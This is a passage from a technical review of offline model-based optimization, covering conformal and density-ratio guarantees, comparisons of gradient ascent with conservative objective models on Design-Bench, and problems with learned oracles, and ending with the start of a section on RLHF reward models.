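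Most of the standard error in the last row comes from designs about five standard deviations from the center of the data, and 5,000 measurements would almost never include one. An engineer who calculated the standard error from the sample would therefore typically get a figure that is far too small. Density ratios should average about 1 over the held-out data, so an average well below 1 suggests that these distant designs are missing.

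### Protein and RNA experiments

Fannjiang and Park tested the procedure on GB1, the antibody-binding protein from the earlier laboratory example, and on 50-letter RNA sequences meant to bind to a target. In both cases they trained surrogates on 5,000 measured sequences, held out another 5,000, and set δ to 0.1. Success meant reaching a minimum mean value.

| | GB1 | RNA |
|---|---|---|
| True values | laboratory measurements of all variants at four sites | simulated binding energy |
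| Menu | 101 temperatures for one method | 78 combinations of methods, settings and surrogates |
| Density ratios | known | estimated |
| Range of targets | 0 to 1.5 (training mean −4.8) | 0.28 to 0.5 (training mean 0.28) |
| Trials | 500 | 200 |
| Trials selecting a failing configuration | below 10% at every target | above 10% for targets over 0.32 |

For GB1, each configuration sets the probability of every amino acid at each of the four sites, so the probability of a sequence is a product of four known numbers. A lower temperature favors sequences with high predictions more strongly and moves the designs further from the data. With known ratios, the procedure always selected a configuration over a broad range of targets, and its selection rate declined gradually for targets above 1. A test that treated predictions as measurements selected a failing configuration in every trial for most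 targets, even though its surrogate was trained on all 10,000 sequences.

When Fannjiang and Park estimated the GB1 ratios from the sequences, the results barely changed. But these ratios are easy to estimate, because the amino acids at the four sites are independent and the engineer only has to count how often each one appears.

The RNA experiment is closer to ordinary practice. Most of its design methods repeatedly modify sequences or retrain a generative model, and none has a formula for q. Fannjiang and Park therefore trained classifiers to distinguish designs from measured sequences and converted the classifiers' outputs into density ratios. The error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit of 10% at the more ambitious targets, although the configurations that failed usually fell just short. The test based on predictions alone was wrong in every trial over much of the range of targets. Enlarging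 the menu to 249 configurations raised the selection rate because some of the added ones were better.

Ratio estimates can be least reliable when designs are far from the data, which is where the engineer most needs them. Fannjiang and Park found that, in this case, many different classifiers can separate the designs from the data almost perfectly while implying very different ratios. The guarantee as stated does not cover these errors, so the procedure is a well-motivated heuristic when the ratios are estimated.

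### Conformal prediction for single designs

An engineer who will make only one design may care more about that design's value than about the average value of the designs a configuration produces. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) use conformal prediction to construct, for a given design, a set of values that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The technique works with any surrogate.

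To check whether a value y is plausible, the engineer provisionally assigns it to the new design. The engineer then calculates the error at each point, including the new design, using a model trained on all the other points. The value y stays in the set of plausible values if the new design's error is no larger than the (1 − δ) quantile of all the errors, weighted by density ratios. Because the design distribution depends on the training data, the engineer must recalculate the ratios for each of these training sets. As before, the design distribution must give no probability to designs that the data could not contain.

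These sets also widen as the search becomes bolder. In experiments with fluorescent proteins, Fannjiang and colleagues trained on 96 to 384 sequences and sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λf̂(x)), so a higher λ means a bolder search. The sets contained the measured brightness about 90–92% of the time, against a target of 90%. But with 96 sequences and λ = 4 or more, many covered the entire range of brightness in the data.

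For red fluorescence, the chance that a set lay entirely above the brightness of one parent protein began to fall once λ exceeded 2, but for blue fluorescence it was still rising at λ = 6. The surrogate's predictions rose with λ in both cases, so they did not show that the red designs needed more caution.

In a second experiment, on the shell proteins of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of the designs at the boldest setting got an infinitely wide set. In the simplest version of the method, this happens when a new design's share of the total weight exceeds δ. With 10,000 calibration designs and δ = 0.1, a density ratio above about 1,100 is enough to cause it.

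Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the sets to choose λ. However, the 90% coverage is an average over random datasets and designs, for a configuration fixed in advance. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that choosing a configuration because its sets look good voids the guarantee.

Correcting for that choice can make the sets useless. Fannjiang and Park tried a version that required the lower bounds for all designs from all configurations to hold at once. With a million designs from each of 101 configurations, each bound must fail no more than about once in a billion times. Their 5,000 measurements were too few for such a bound, so the method never selected anything. Their main procedure avoids the problem because it uses an average, in which errors on different designs can cancel.

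### Setting a limit on the density ratio

Prinster and colleagues use the data to choose a level of conservatism directly. They start from a safe distribution p₀, whose failure rate is already acceptable, and a bolder distribution q that the engineer would like to use. They then draw designs with probability proportional to

min(q(x), βp₀(x))

Increasing β moves the design distribution from the safe one toward the bold one. The engineer raises β in steps, estimates the failure rate at each step from reweighted measurements of safe designs, and stops before the estimate exceeds a tolerance α. The estimate includes an allowance for the possibility that the next design fails.

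The resulting expected failure rate is at most α + max(α, 1 − α)ε, where ε bounds the average relative change in β when one data point replaces another. For example, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 24%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice.

In their test on artificial sequence-design problems, more than 80% of the designs soon became infeasible without the limit. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. The search measured new designs in every round, so this result is only indirect evidence about offline design. The guarantee limits failures, such as proteins that a cell cannot produce, but does not ensure that the designs improve.

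*ConfHit* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) addresses the case in which an engineer will test a batch of designs and needs only one to succeed. The method compares the generated designs with measured failures, again using density ratios, and returns the smallest batch it can certify. The probability that it returns a batch with no successes is at most δ. If it cannot certify even the largest batch, it reports that instead.

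### Why gradient ascent fits poorly

Gradient ascent from a fixed starting point always produces the same final design, so the design distribution puts all its weight on one point. In a continuous space, that distribution has no density relative to the data distribution, and the guarantee does not apply. A careless calculation would still appear to certify the design. Every wⱼ is zero unless the held-out data happen to include that exact design, so the large-sample formula gives a correction of zero with a standard error of zero, which amounts to treating the surrogate's prediction as the truth.

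When the search starts from random points, the final designs follow a distribution, but it has no formula. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest estimating it by simulating the search many times, which requires no measurements. But many starting points may lead to the same few peaks, and the RNA experiment shows that ratios are hard to estimate for designs far from the data.

Adding noise to the final design would give it a known density, but the effective sample size falls quickly when many variables shift. Suppose Superconductor's 86 variables were independent and normal, and a configuration shifted each by 0.3 standard deviations without changing its spread. The total distance would be about 2.8, less than the 3.4 that COMs training allows on average. Even if the engineer held out all 17,010 training designs, the effective sample size would be only about 7.

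## How well-tuned gradient ascent compares with conservative methods

Kim and colleagues express the field's usual view that models trained with methods designed for offline problems are more robust away from the data and so help to find better designs. Some Design-Bench results support a rival claim, that simple search on an ordinary surrogate, with sensible scaling, often scores as well as methods built for conservatism. An ordinary surrogate is fitted by squared error alone, with no penalty on distant designs. The score is that of the best of 128 candidates, averaged over eight runs.

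The original evidence supported a slightly weaker claim. In 2022, Trabucco and colleagues described plain gradient ascent as competitive with complex generative methods on four of the eight Design-Bench tasks. They also found that CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, was competitive with several sophisticated methods on four tasks when applied to the surrogate. Comparing gradient ascent with conservative objective models (COMs) is the more direct test, but neither statement was about COMs.

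### What "well-tuned" means

The gradient ascent in Design-Bench follows a fixed recipe:

- Normalize each design variable and the measured values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For discrete tasks, search over log-probabilities instead of letters.
- Multiply the step size by √d, where d is the number of variables.
- Start from the 128 best designs in the dataset.
- Take 200 steps and submit the results.

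"Well-tuned" is a generous description, because nobody adjusts the recipe to the task. "Well-scaled" would be more accurate.

Normalizing the values matters because raw scores are below 1 in TF Bind 8 but reach several hundred in Ant. A step size that suits one would be wildly wrong for the other. Normalizing the designs has a subtler effect. If variable i has a standard deviation of σᵢ in the data, a step in normalized units changes the raw variable by

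Δxᵢ = η σᵢ² ∂f̂/∂xᵢ

apart from a constant for the scale of the values. If two variables have the same raw slope but one varies a tenth as much in the data, that variable moves only a hundredth as far. The search therefore makes small changes to variables that the dataset hardly explored.

The factor √d has a similar purpose. If the surrogate is linear and the normalized variables are independent, its gradient has a length of at most about 1 for any number of variables d, because the measured values have a standard deviation of 1. But the typical distance between two designs, √(2d), grows with d. Multiplying the step size by √d lets each step cover the same share of that distance in every task.

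Trabucco and colleagues found that the same gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse on Hopper without normalization. They suggest that normalization also makes the surrogate's training more consistent. A study that compares a new method with unnormalized gradient ascent could therefore report a large gain that would disappear if the baseline were normalized, which takes only a few lines of code.

### The results of 2022

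The table gives the 2022 scores with their standard deviations across runs. Each ensemble has five surrogates. One version runs gradient ascent on their average prediction, and the other runs it on the lowest of the five predictions.

| Task | Best training design | Gradient ascent | Ensemble average | Ensemble minimum | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 ± 0.025 | 0.986 ± 0.012 | 0.984 ± 0.012 | 0.973 ± 0.016 |
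| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 ± 0.024 | 0.499 ± 0.017 | 0.506 ± 0.009 | 0.439 ± 0.033 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 ± 0.023 | 0.445 ± 0.080 | 0.479 ± 0.064 | 0.944 ± 0.016 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 ± 0.022 | 0.892 ± 0.011 | 0.889 ± 0.011 | 0.949 ± 0.015 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 1.035 ± 0.482 | 1.586 ± 0.454 | 1.391 ± 0.589 | 2.056 ± 0.314 |

COMs clearly outperforms plain gradient ascent on Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper. On Superconductor, gradient ascent scores about 15 K higher (96 K against 81 K), a gap of more than five standard errors. The two methods nearly tie on TF Bind 8, though COMs may be slightly behind. The Design-Bench paper's table of raw scores and Trabucco and colleagues' earlier paper on COMs both list COMs at 0.945 on TF Bind 8 instead of 0.973.

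On Ant, plain gradient ascent lowers the best robot's score from about 164 at the start to about −100 after optimization, in raw units. On D'Kitty, the score stays roughly the same.

The COMs paper averages its results over seven tasks, these five plus two sequence tasks, one on protein fluorescence and one on gene expression. COMs scores highest at 0.985, followed by the ensemble average at 0.852. But its whole lead comes from Ant and Hopper. Without those two tasks, the averages are 0.779 for COMs, 0.787 for the ensemble average and 0.786 for plain gradient ascent.

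The Hopper win deserves the least weight of the three. *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (2022) reports that values in the Hopper dataset go up to 1,362, while the task's own simulator gives the same designs at most 787. On the normalized scale, 787 is 0.55, although the benchmark lists the best training design at 1.0. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023) omits the task because of this mismatch, which it describes as an apparently known bug.

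The simulator scored every method's designs in the same way, so the labels alone do not explain COMs' lead. But that lead may not be robust. In a modified version of Hopper, Chen and colleagues obtained a best value of 1,443 ± 947 with gradient ascent and 1,139 ± 712 with COMs. COMs no longer had the advantage there, although with that much variation between runs, gradient ascent's higher value could easily be due to chance.

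On the neural architecture task, NAS, other simple search methods did much better than gradient ascent. Every version of gradient ascent scored 0.433, just below the 0.436 of the best design in the training data, and COMs scored only slightly higher at 0.459. CMA-ES reached 0.985, and Bayesian optimization of a surrogate reached 1.079. On problems of this kind, the choice of search method may matter more than the choice between a conservative and an ordinary surrogate.

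### The same comparison in 2026

Newer papers include reruns of the old methods, so the 2022 scores can be checked. The main source of these reruns is *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024). *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* takes most of its baseline scores from that paper, and Lyu and colleagues take some of theirs from it, so the three papers are not three independent replications.

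The 2022 paper and both 2026 papers appear to use the same version of the benchmark. The scores they list for the best training designs match on all five tasks that the 2026 papers use, and they normalize scores in the same way.

The two 2026 papers also introduce the methods DAR and UGTL. DAR, Lyu and colleagues' ranking method, searches its surrogate by gradient ascent. UGTL builds paths of improving designs from the data and trains a diffusion model on them. The table's last column shows how many of the 19 specialized methods in *Rethinking Learnability* scored higher than plain gradient ascent.

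| Task | Gradient ascent, rerun | COMs, rerun | Better of DAR and UGTL | Specialized methods ahead of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.969 ± 0.021 | 0.953 ± 0.038 | 0.988 ± 0.008 (DAR) | 3 of 19 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.646 ± 0.037 | 0.644 ± 0.052 | 0.686 ± 0.056 (DAR) | 7 of 19 |
| Superconductor | 0.510 ± 0.028 | 0.460 ± 0.040 | 0.535 ± 0.030 (UGTL) | 1 of 19 |
| D'Kitty | 0.853 ± 0.018 | 0.949 ± 0.016 | 0.959 ± 0.006 (DAR) | 16 of 19 |
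| Ant | 0.273 ± 0.023 | 0.916 ± 0.026 | 0.958 ± 0.012 (UGTL) | 17 of 19 |

The scores for gradient ascent and COMs are close to those of 2022, and the results now differ clearly by task. Most specialized methods still score below plain gradient ascent on Superconductor and the two DNA tasks, but nearly all of them beat it on the two robot tasks.

Four years of work have hardly changed the top scores on some tasks. The highest TF Bind 8 score in the 2022 table was 0.986, and DAR's is 0.988. On Superconductor, UGTL improves on the 2022 gradient ascent score by 0.017, or about 3 K, which is little more than one standard error. On Ant, the score has risen from 0.293 with gradient ascent to 0.958, but COMs had already scored 0.944 when the benchmark came out in 2022.

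CMA-ES has no conservative penalty, yet its average score of 1.712 on Ant is the highest of all 25 methods in *Rethinking Learnability*. The standard deviation is 0.754, so although simple search can evidently find excellent Ant robots, an engineer with one attempt could not count on it to do so. On D'Kitty, CMA-ES scores 0.725, well below the best training design.

Across the five tasks, COMs has an average rank of 10.3 out of 25, while plain gradient ascent and its two ensemble versions rank between 11.6 and 12.0. The methods look almost equal by rank because ranks ignore the size of the differences in score. By average score, COMs leads plain gradient ascent by 0.784 to 0.650, but the lead nearly disappears when Ant is excluded (0.752 to 0.745).

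So the claim holds for three of these five tasks and fails for two. Simple search often matches conservative methods, but the exceptions include a failure much larger than any of gradient ascent's gains.

### Is gradient ascent conservative in disguise?

Gradient ascent may do well because its settings already restrict how far it moves from the data, in which case the benchmark is comparing two kinds of conservatism. A fixed number of steps acts as regularization, starting from the top 128 designs keeps the search near good data, and normalization limits changes to variables that vary little in the data.

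The idea has some support, but Ant and D'Kitty show its limits. On Ant, the same recipe of 200 steps took the search far past the good designs, so any restraint the recipe provides was not enough. COMs seems to have been too cautious on Superconductor, where its penalty and its 50 steps probably kept it from improvements that the less restricted search found.

The two methods differ in both the penalty and the number of steps, so the benchmark scores don't show how much each contributes. Part of COMs' lead on Ant could come from stopping earlier. This is plausible because, in the COMs paper's own curves, plain gradient ascent reached good designs and then lost them. A fairer test would try both methods with the same range of step counts on every task.

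Ensembles may also add hidden conservatism, particularly when gradient ascent maximizes the lowest of five predictions. If ensembles helped because of pessimism, maximizing the minimum should clearly beat maximizing the average, which is not pessimistic. In 2022 the two scored about the same on every task in the table, so any benefit probably came from averaging out the errors of individual networks. Even that benefit is doubtful on Ant, where the rerun scores are 0.306 for the average, 0.282 for the minimum and 0.273 for a single surrogate.

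The best evidence for hidden conservatism comes from newer methods that run gradient ascent on a surrogate without any penalty. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* introduces one such method, RaM, which trains the surrogate to rank lists of 1,000 designs correctly. Ranking leaves the scale of the predictions arbitrary, so RaM normalizes them before gradient ascent. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, RaM scores 0.940 on Ant, 0.951 on D'Kitty and 0.514 on Superconductor, matching the better of COMs and gradient ascent on each task.

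However, RaM's steps are very small. For continuous tasks it takes 200 steps of size 0.001, so the step size times the number of steps is 0.2, compared with about 19 for COMs on Ant. With the plain update in RaM's pseudocode and a gradient of length 1, a design would move by only 0.2, while two normalized Ant designs are typically about 11 apart. The actual distance is uncertain because a neural network's gradient can be much larger than 1. Still, RaM may be taking some of the most cautious steps in the benchmark, even though it has no explicit conservatism.

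Better training also seems to contribute. The RaM paper compared ten training losses within the same method, and two ranking losses came first and second, ahead of squared error. The paper also tested five kinds of surrogate on designs outside the training range and compared their errors with the scores of their final designs. On three of the five tasks, surrogates with lower squared error tended to produce worse designs. A measure of how well the surrogate identified the top designs predicted the final scores better than squared error did on every task, though its rank correlation with those scores was below 0.3 on three of the five. These results suggest that a surrogate that ranks designs more accurately can provide some of the benefit that researchers attribute to conservatism.

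### Are the tasks too easy?

TF Bind 8 is too easy to distinguish good methods. The full dataset contains every possible sequence, so no design can score above 1, and a method that scores 0.986 can be beaten by at most 0.014. The leading methods also have similar scores on TF Bind 10 and Superconductor, but this ceiling isn't the reason, because those scores are still far from the top of the scale.

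*ExPT* (2023) leaves out the Superconductor task because the learned oracle's scores correlated only weakly with the measured values. This finding conflicts with the high rank correlation that Trabucco and colleagues report. Score differences of a few hundredths on this task may therefore be weak evidence about real materials.

The choice of tasks in a benchmark also affects how often the method seems to matter. Trabucco and colleagues considered adding the protein and gene expression tasks from the COMs paper to Design-Bench, but dropped both because the offline methods were impossible to tell apart on them. Gradient ascent and COMs both scored 0.864 on the protein task, and they scored 0.695 and 0.699 respectively on the gene expression task. Dropping such tasks is sensible when building a benchmark, but it means that Design-Bench underrepresents problems on which simple search does as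 well as any other method.

*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from outside the benchmark. The researchers tested gradient ascent offline on DNA sequences that control gene activity. They expected the search to exploit the surrogate's errors and produce poor designs, but it did well. They tentatively suggest that the distribution of these sequences, or the way they divided their data, may have made the problem easier. The paper leaves open whether such failures occur in this kind of design at all.

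The robot tasks are hard for a reason that may not apply to most design problems. A robot's score depends on both its body and the controller that moves it. Trabucco and colleagues trained each controller on bodies close to a default design, adding noise with a standard deviation of only 3% of the allowed range for Ant and 1% for D'Kitty. A body far from the default is therefore unlike those its controller was trained on, which probably makes true performance drop quickly away from the data. Conservatism helps when that happens, so although the results on Ant are evidence for conservative methods, the task's construction favors them.

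### Are the competitors poorly tuned?

Eleven of the 19 specialized methods in *Rethinking Learnability* have a worse average rank than plain gradient ascent. Most of them looked better in the papers that introduced them. Chemingui and colleagues' policy-guided search scored 0.949 on Ant in their own tests but 0.715 in the *Rethinking Learnability* rerun. This difference of 0.234 is larger than the gap between most pairs of methods.

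The method of Yao and colleagues, which adjusts its penalty with a source critic, ranked first in their comparison. In *Rethinking Learnability* it has an average rank of 21.1 out of 25 and scores 0.038 on Ant. The results are not directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues scored a single submitted design while the later paper scored the best of 128. But the Ant score is far below that of the best training design, which suggests that the settings or the implementation did not suit the task.

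Poor tuning can therefore explain why some elaborate methods lose to gradient ascent. It explains the COMs results less convincingly, since COMs scored similarly in 2022 and in the rerun. Superconductor is the only task where tuning might have changed the outcome. COMs used its default threshold there, and a looser one might have closed the gap, but the published comparisons do not test this.

Gradient ascent is poorly tuned too, since 200 steps is clearly far too many on Ant. Newer methods sometimes get more tuning. For example, UGTL uses a different tolerance for D'Kitty and a different target value for TF Bind 8 than for the other tasks. Such adjustments are legitimate if they are based only on the dataset. But if the baseline has no task-specific settings, the comparison measures the effect of tuning as well as the difference between the methods.

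If the first rerun of a baseline used a bad setting, every later paper that copies its score repeats the result, and the agreement between tables looks like replication. A useful experiment, which none of these papers reports, would give gradient ascent, COMs and a ranking method the same number of settings to choose from, the same offline rule for choosing them, and the same limits on distance.

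### When explicit conservatism is worth its cost

COMs takes more computation than ordinary training, because each update of the surrogate first requires 50 steps of gradient ascent. The extra computation hardly matters when a laboratory test takes days. The larger drawback is that COMs can prevent improvement, such as the 15 K on Superconductor.

That loss is small compared with the possible gain. In the 2022 scores, COMs is 0.079 below gradient ascent on Superconductor and 0.651 above it on Ant. If a new problem must resemble one of these two, and a point of normalized score is worth the same in both, COMs has the higher expected score when the chance of a problem like Ant is above about 11%. If the engineer can test the candidates and return to the best measured design when they all fail, gradient ascent scores at least 0.565 on Ant, and the break-even chance rises to about 17%.

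These percentages come from only two tasks, but they show why an engineer might reasonably use COMs even though it does worse than simple search on some problems. An engineer who has only one attempt and doesn't know how the objective behaves away from the data should probably start with a conservative method.

The engineer often knows something about the records and the design problem. If the records come from small variations on one working design, and experience says that larger changes tend to break it, the problem resembles Ant. If they cover a large share of the possible designs, as the TF Bind 8 data do, normalized gradient ascent is likely to be as good as a conservative method and is simpler to check. In either case, a surrogate trained to rank designs, used with short steps, is a promising option. On the five tasks in the rerun it was at most slightly worse than COMs or gradient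 ascent, but its step settings also came from earlier work on the same benchmark and may not suit a new problem.

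## How the scoring rule changes the best amount of caution

The best score among 128 candidates is useful to a laboratory that can test all 128. An engineer who will build only one design needs to know how good that design is likely to be. The batch's median score is a rough guide, because half of the candidates do at least that well.

Suppose the best measured design has a value of 10. A cautious method produces candidates that are all worth 11. Each candidate from a bold method has a 5% chance of being worth 15 and is otherwise worth 4, and the surrogate's predictions do not distinguish the good candidates from the bad ones.

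| Scoring rule | Cautious method | Bold method |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 128, on average | 11 | 14.98 |
| Median candidate | 11 | 4 |
| Single design, on average | 11 | 4.55 |

The bold method has the higher average result once the engineer can test 20 candidates. If the engineer can also fall back on the old design, five tests are enough.

The best regularization strength shifts in the same way. In the earlier example, candidates at distance r have true gains that average 2r − r² and have a standard deviation of r. If the best of K independent candidates lies m standard deviations above the average, its expected gain is (2 + m)r − r², which peaks at

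r = 1 + m/2

The best distance r is 1 for a single test, about 1.8 for ten tests and 2.3 for 128. The matching penalty weights, λ = 1/r, are 1, 0.56 and 0.43.

This calculation assumes that the candidates' true gains are independent. If the gains have a correlation of ρ, the best candidate lies only m√(1 − ρ) standard deviations above the average. With ρ = 0.96, the best distance for 128 tests falls from 2.3 to about 1.3, because a batch of near-copies provides little more than one attempt. Gradient ascent may have produced such a batch on NAS, the neural architecture task, where its best and median scores were both 0.433.

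Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025), in *Diversity By Design*, prove that a method maximizing the average value of its designs will propose only the best ones, which may all be alike. Their own method rewards batches that match the variety among good measured designs. Its median design scores worse, but they argue that the median often matters less.

### Submitting one design

An engineer who submits one design will usually pick the candidate with the highest prediction instead of a random one. This pick scores above the median candidate if the predictions rank the candidates well, but it can score below the median if the top prediction is an overestimate.

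*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) gives a marketing example with 50 pieces of content, each written by people or refined with AI. The option the offline model ranked first came 43rd in actual open rate, below the average human-written option. The model's top 30 included five of the six options that beat the best human-written one. The paper treats this as evidence that the model is useful for shortlisting, but a random 30 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time.

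### Typical designs on Design-Bench

Trabucco and colleagues also report the median of each batch. The table leaves out the drug-molecule task because its medians are on inconsistent scales, and the paper reports no medians for Hopper.

| Task | Best training design | Gradient ascent, median | COMs, median | CMA-ES, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 | 0.537 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.484 |
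| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.287 | 0.591 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 | −0.045 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 | 0.684 |

The typical design from a conservative method can be worse than the best design already known. On Ant, the best of 128 COMs designs scores 0.944, but the median is 0.519, below the best training design's 0.565. On Superconductor, the median COMs design reaches about 71 K, compared with 74 K for the best training design and 88 K for the median gradient ascent design. The median COMs design clearly beats the best training design only on TF Bind 8. One reason is that most of the measured designs a search can start from are worse than the best one, so a candidate can improve on its starting point and still be worse than the best measured design.

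The ranking of COMs and CMA-ES on Ant reverses when the scoring rule changes, much as it does for the two methods in the example. CMA-ES leads by 1.214 to 0.944 on the best of 128, but its median score is negative, so its typical robot is worse than every robot in the full dataset. Its lead on the best of 128 is only about one standard error, but the reruns in *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* and *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* also gave CMA-ES a higher average than COMs.

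Gradient ascent and COMs are an exception to this pattern. Gradient ascent is bolder, yet it has the higher median on four of the six tasks, so boldness does more than widen the spread of results. On TF Bind 8, the two methods nearly tie on the best of 128, and gradient ascent leads by 0.112 on the median. Where the surrogate's slopes are reliable, moving further improves the whole batch, so an engineer who will build one design doesn't always need more caution.

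In *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization*, the median score on Ant was 0.141 for gradient ascent and 0.525 for COMs. The paper's own method, BONET, trains a transformer on sequences of measured designs sorted from worst to best, then uses it to continue the sequence. BONET's median on Ant was 0.819, so a typical proposed design can be much better than the best training design.

### Learned oracles

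An oracle that uses a simulator or a table of measurements gives a low score to a bold design that fails. But Superconductor's oracle is a random forest, which can be wrong about the same distant designs as the surrogate.

A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so its prediction stops changing beyond a variable's outermost threshold. Suppose such an oracle is accurate in the worked example up to r = 1.5, where the data end and the true gain is 0.75. It would predict about 0.75 for every design further out. A search with λ = 0.25 ends at r = 4, where the true gain is −8, but the oracle would score that design at about 0.75, so the measured loss from too little caution would be about 0.25 instead of 9. The forest can also undervalue bold designs, since its predictions cannot exceed the highest measured value.

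Taking the best of 128 candidates also favors those that the oracle overrates. With a typical oracle error of 9.5 K, Ma and Zhao's formula for unfavorable cases gives an inflation of at least 14 K, about the size of gradient ascent's lead over COMs on Superconductor. Gradient ascent also leads by about 17 K on the median, which involves no such selection, so lucky errors in single candidates probably do not explain the result, though an error across the whole region that gradient ascent reaches still could.

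The median COMs design falls 3 K short of the best training design, a gap that is also well within the forest's typical error. The shortfall on Ant is better evidence because it was measured in a simulator.

Another weakness is that Design-Bench compares the forest's predictions for new materials with measured values for old ones. *Anchored Scenario Coverage for Failure-Aware First-Hit Batch Inverse Design* (2026) avoids this mismatch in its own superconductor benchmark by training an oracle once, freezing it, and using its predictions for both old and new materials. The oracle can still be wrong far from its training data.

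### Changing the oracle changes the ranking

In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested how much rankings depend on the oracle. They used the gene expression and protein fluorescence tasks that Trabucco and colleagues had left out of the final benchmark. For each task, they trained the Design-Bench oracle five times, changing only the random seed, and ranked 12 design methods by their best candidates.

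On the protein task, three methods came first under at least one of the five oracles. On the gene expression task, CMA-ES ranked from second to eighth. Plain gradient ascent beat COMs under three oracles and lost under two. Some of these changes in rank are unsurprising, because many methods score nearly the same on these tasks and a tiny change can reorder them. But using a different type of oracle for the protein task moved one method from last place to second, and COMs from sixth to eleventh.

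Surana and colleagues also found that the gene expression oracle gave a score of 0.78 to a sequence of all As and 0.86 to a sequence of all Ts, although the highest score in the data is 0.73. To check such an oracle against real measurements, they trained a similar network on 1% of the TF Bind 8 sequences. Its errors were especially large for the best and worst sequences, and a design benchmark depends most on accurate scores for the best ones.

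They then checked whether basic properties of the proposed DNA sequences, such as the share of each letter, fell within the middle 99% of the data. About 65% of the COMs sequences passed, compared with fewer than 30% of those from gradient ascent and fewer than 30% of those from BootGen, which ranked first under all five gene expression oracles. A sequence that fails this check may still be good, but the failures mean that the oracle was scoring many sequences unlike its training data. The high scores of less conservative methods are therefore weak evidence that their designs would work in a laboratory.

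*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) still uses a learned oracle that follows the Design-Bench protocol, as well as both tasks that Surana and colleagues criticized.

### Reproducing the scores

Surana and colleagues trace part of the problem to how Design-Bench was released. Its code trains these sequence oracles without a fixed seed, and the release did not include the trained models, so each research group gets a slightly different oracle.

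Exact oracles do not guarantee reproducible scores either. The BONET paper reports that the results of two 2021 methods, NEMO and RoMA, could not be reproduced on the latest version of Design-Bench. It does not give a cause, which could be the benchmark, the settings or the implementations. Trabucco and colleagues say their scores differ from earlier ones because they standardized how the datasets are made. Yao, Gee and Bastani leave out the Ant task because of reproducibility issues, although much of the evidence for conservative methods comes from it.

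The number of candidates also varies between papers. The BONET comparison uses 256 candidates instead of 128 on most tasks. If results are normally distributed, the larger number raises the expected best score by about 0.2 standard deviations. This most helps methods whose batches are varied.

The original results also appear to contain a copying error. The table of best-of-128 scores lists 0.445 on Ant for MINs, a generative method, but the method's median on Ant is 0.618, and the best of a batch cannot be worse than its median. The MINs entries for Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty are identical to those for gradient ascent on the ensemble average. Converting the raw Ant score of 505.5 to the table's scale gives about 0.91, which would put MINs just behind COMs.

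### Scoring movement away from the data

Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, study design problems with several objectives, such as a motor's efficiency and its cost. The goal is to find the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. For a group of designs P, let s(P) be the average squared distance between their true objective values and the front. Then

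s(new designs) ≥ s(measured designs) − d

where d measures how much the objective values of the two groups differ. If the measured designs have s = 0.5 and the engineer wants s = 0.1, d must be at least 0.4. New designs therefore cannot be better on average unless their values differ from those in the data. But values can also differ by being worse, so a large d does not imply an improvement. The inequality concerns differences in objective values and does not say how far the designs themselves must move.

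Holly and colleagues compared generative methods with evolutionary searches of a surrogate on eight test functions with exact formulas. Their two scoring rules differ in much the same way as the best of 128 and the median. Hypervolume is the volume of outcomes that at least one design in the batch matches or beats, so a few excellent designs can earn a high score and poor ones don't lower it. Generational distance is based on the designs' average distance to the Pareto front, so poor designs worsen the score.

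The best evolutionary and generative methods had hypervolumes within about 6% of each other on all eight functions, but the evolutionary methods had a lower generational distance on every one. On DTLZ2, the hypervolumes were 12.44 for the evolutionary method and 12.39 for the generative one, while the generational distances were 0.02 and 0.16. The generative methods stayed closer to the data in objective values, so here the more cautious methods did worse on the average-based score, as COMs did on Superconductor.

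Holly and colleagues then removed the best designs from the data in stages. The generational distance rose from 0.11 to 0.17 for evolutionary methods and from 0.33 to 0.46 for generative ones. They conclude that generative methods degrade more when good designs lie further from the data. The generative methods did have the larger absolute increase, but their relative increase was smaller (39% against 55%). The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of caution, because the two types of method differ in other ways and some of the evolutionary searches used conservative surrogates.

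These results are a reason not to treat distance from the data as good or bad in itself. Kim and colleagues describe a novelty score that averages the distance from each candidate to the nearest measured design. A batch of useless designs could maximize this score. A more informative benchmark would use exact oracles and report the best and median true values at each distance, so engineers could find the right amount of caution for the number of designs they can test.

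## Optimizing a learned reward under a KL constraint

Researchers who tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have plotted true value against distance in this way, with KL divergence as the distance. Their problem has the same parts as offline design. The design is a response to a prompt, and the true objective is how much people like the response. The surrogate is a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from a fixed set of human choices between pairs of them.

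The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

where r is the true reward. If the reward of y₁ is higher by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

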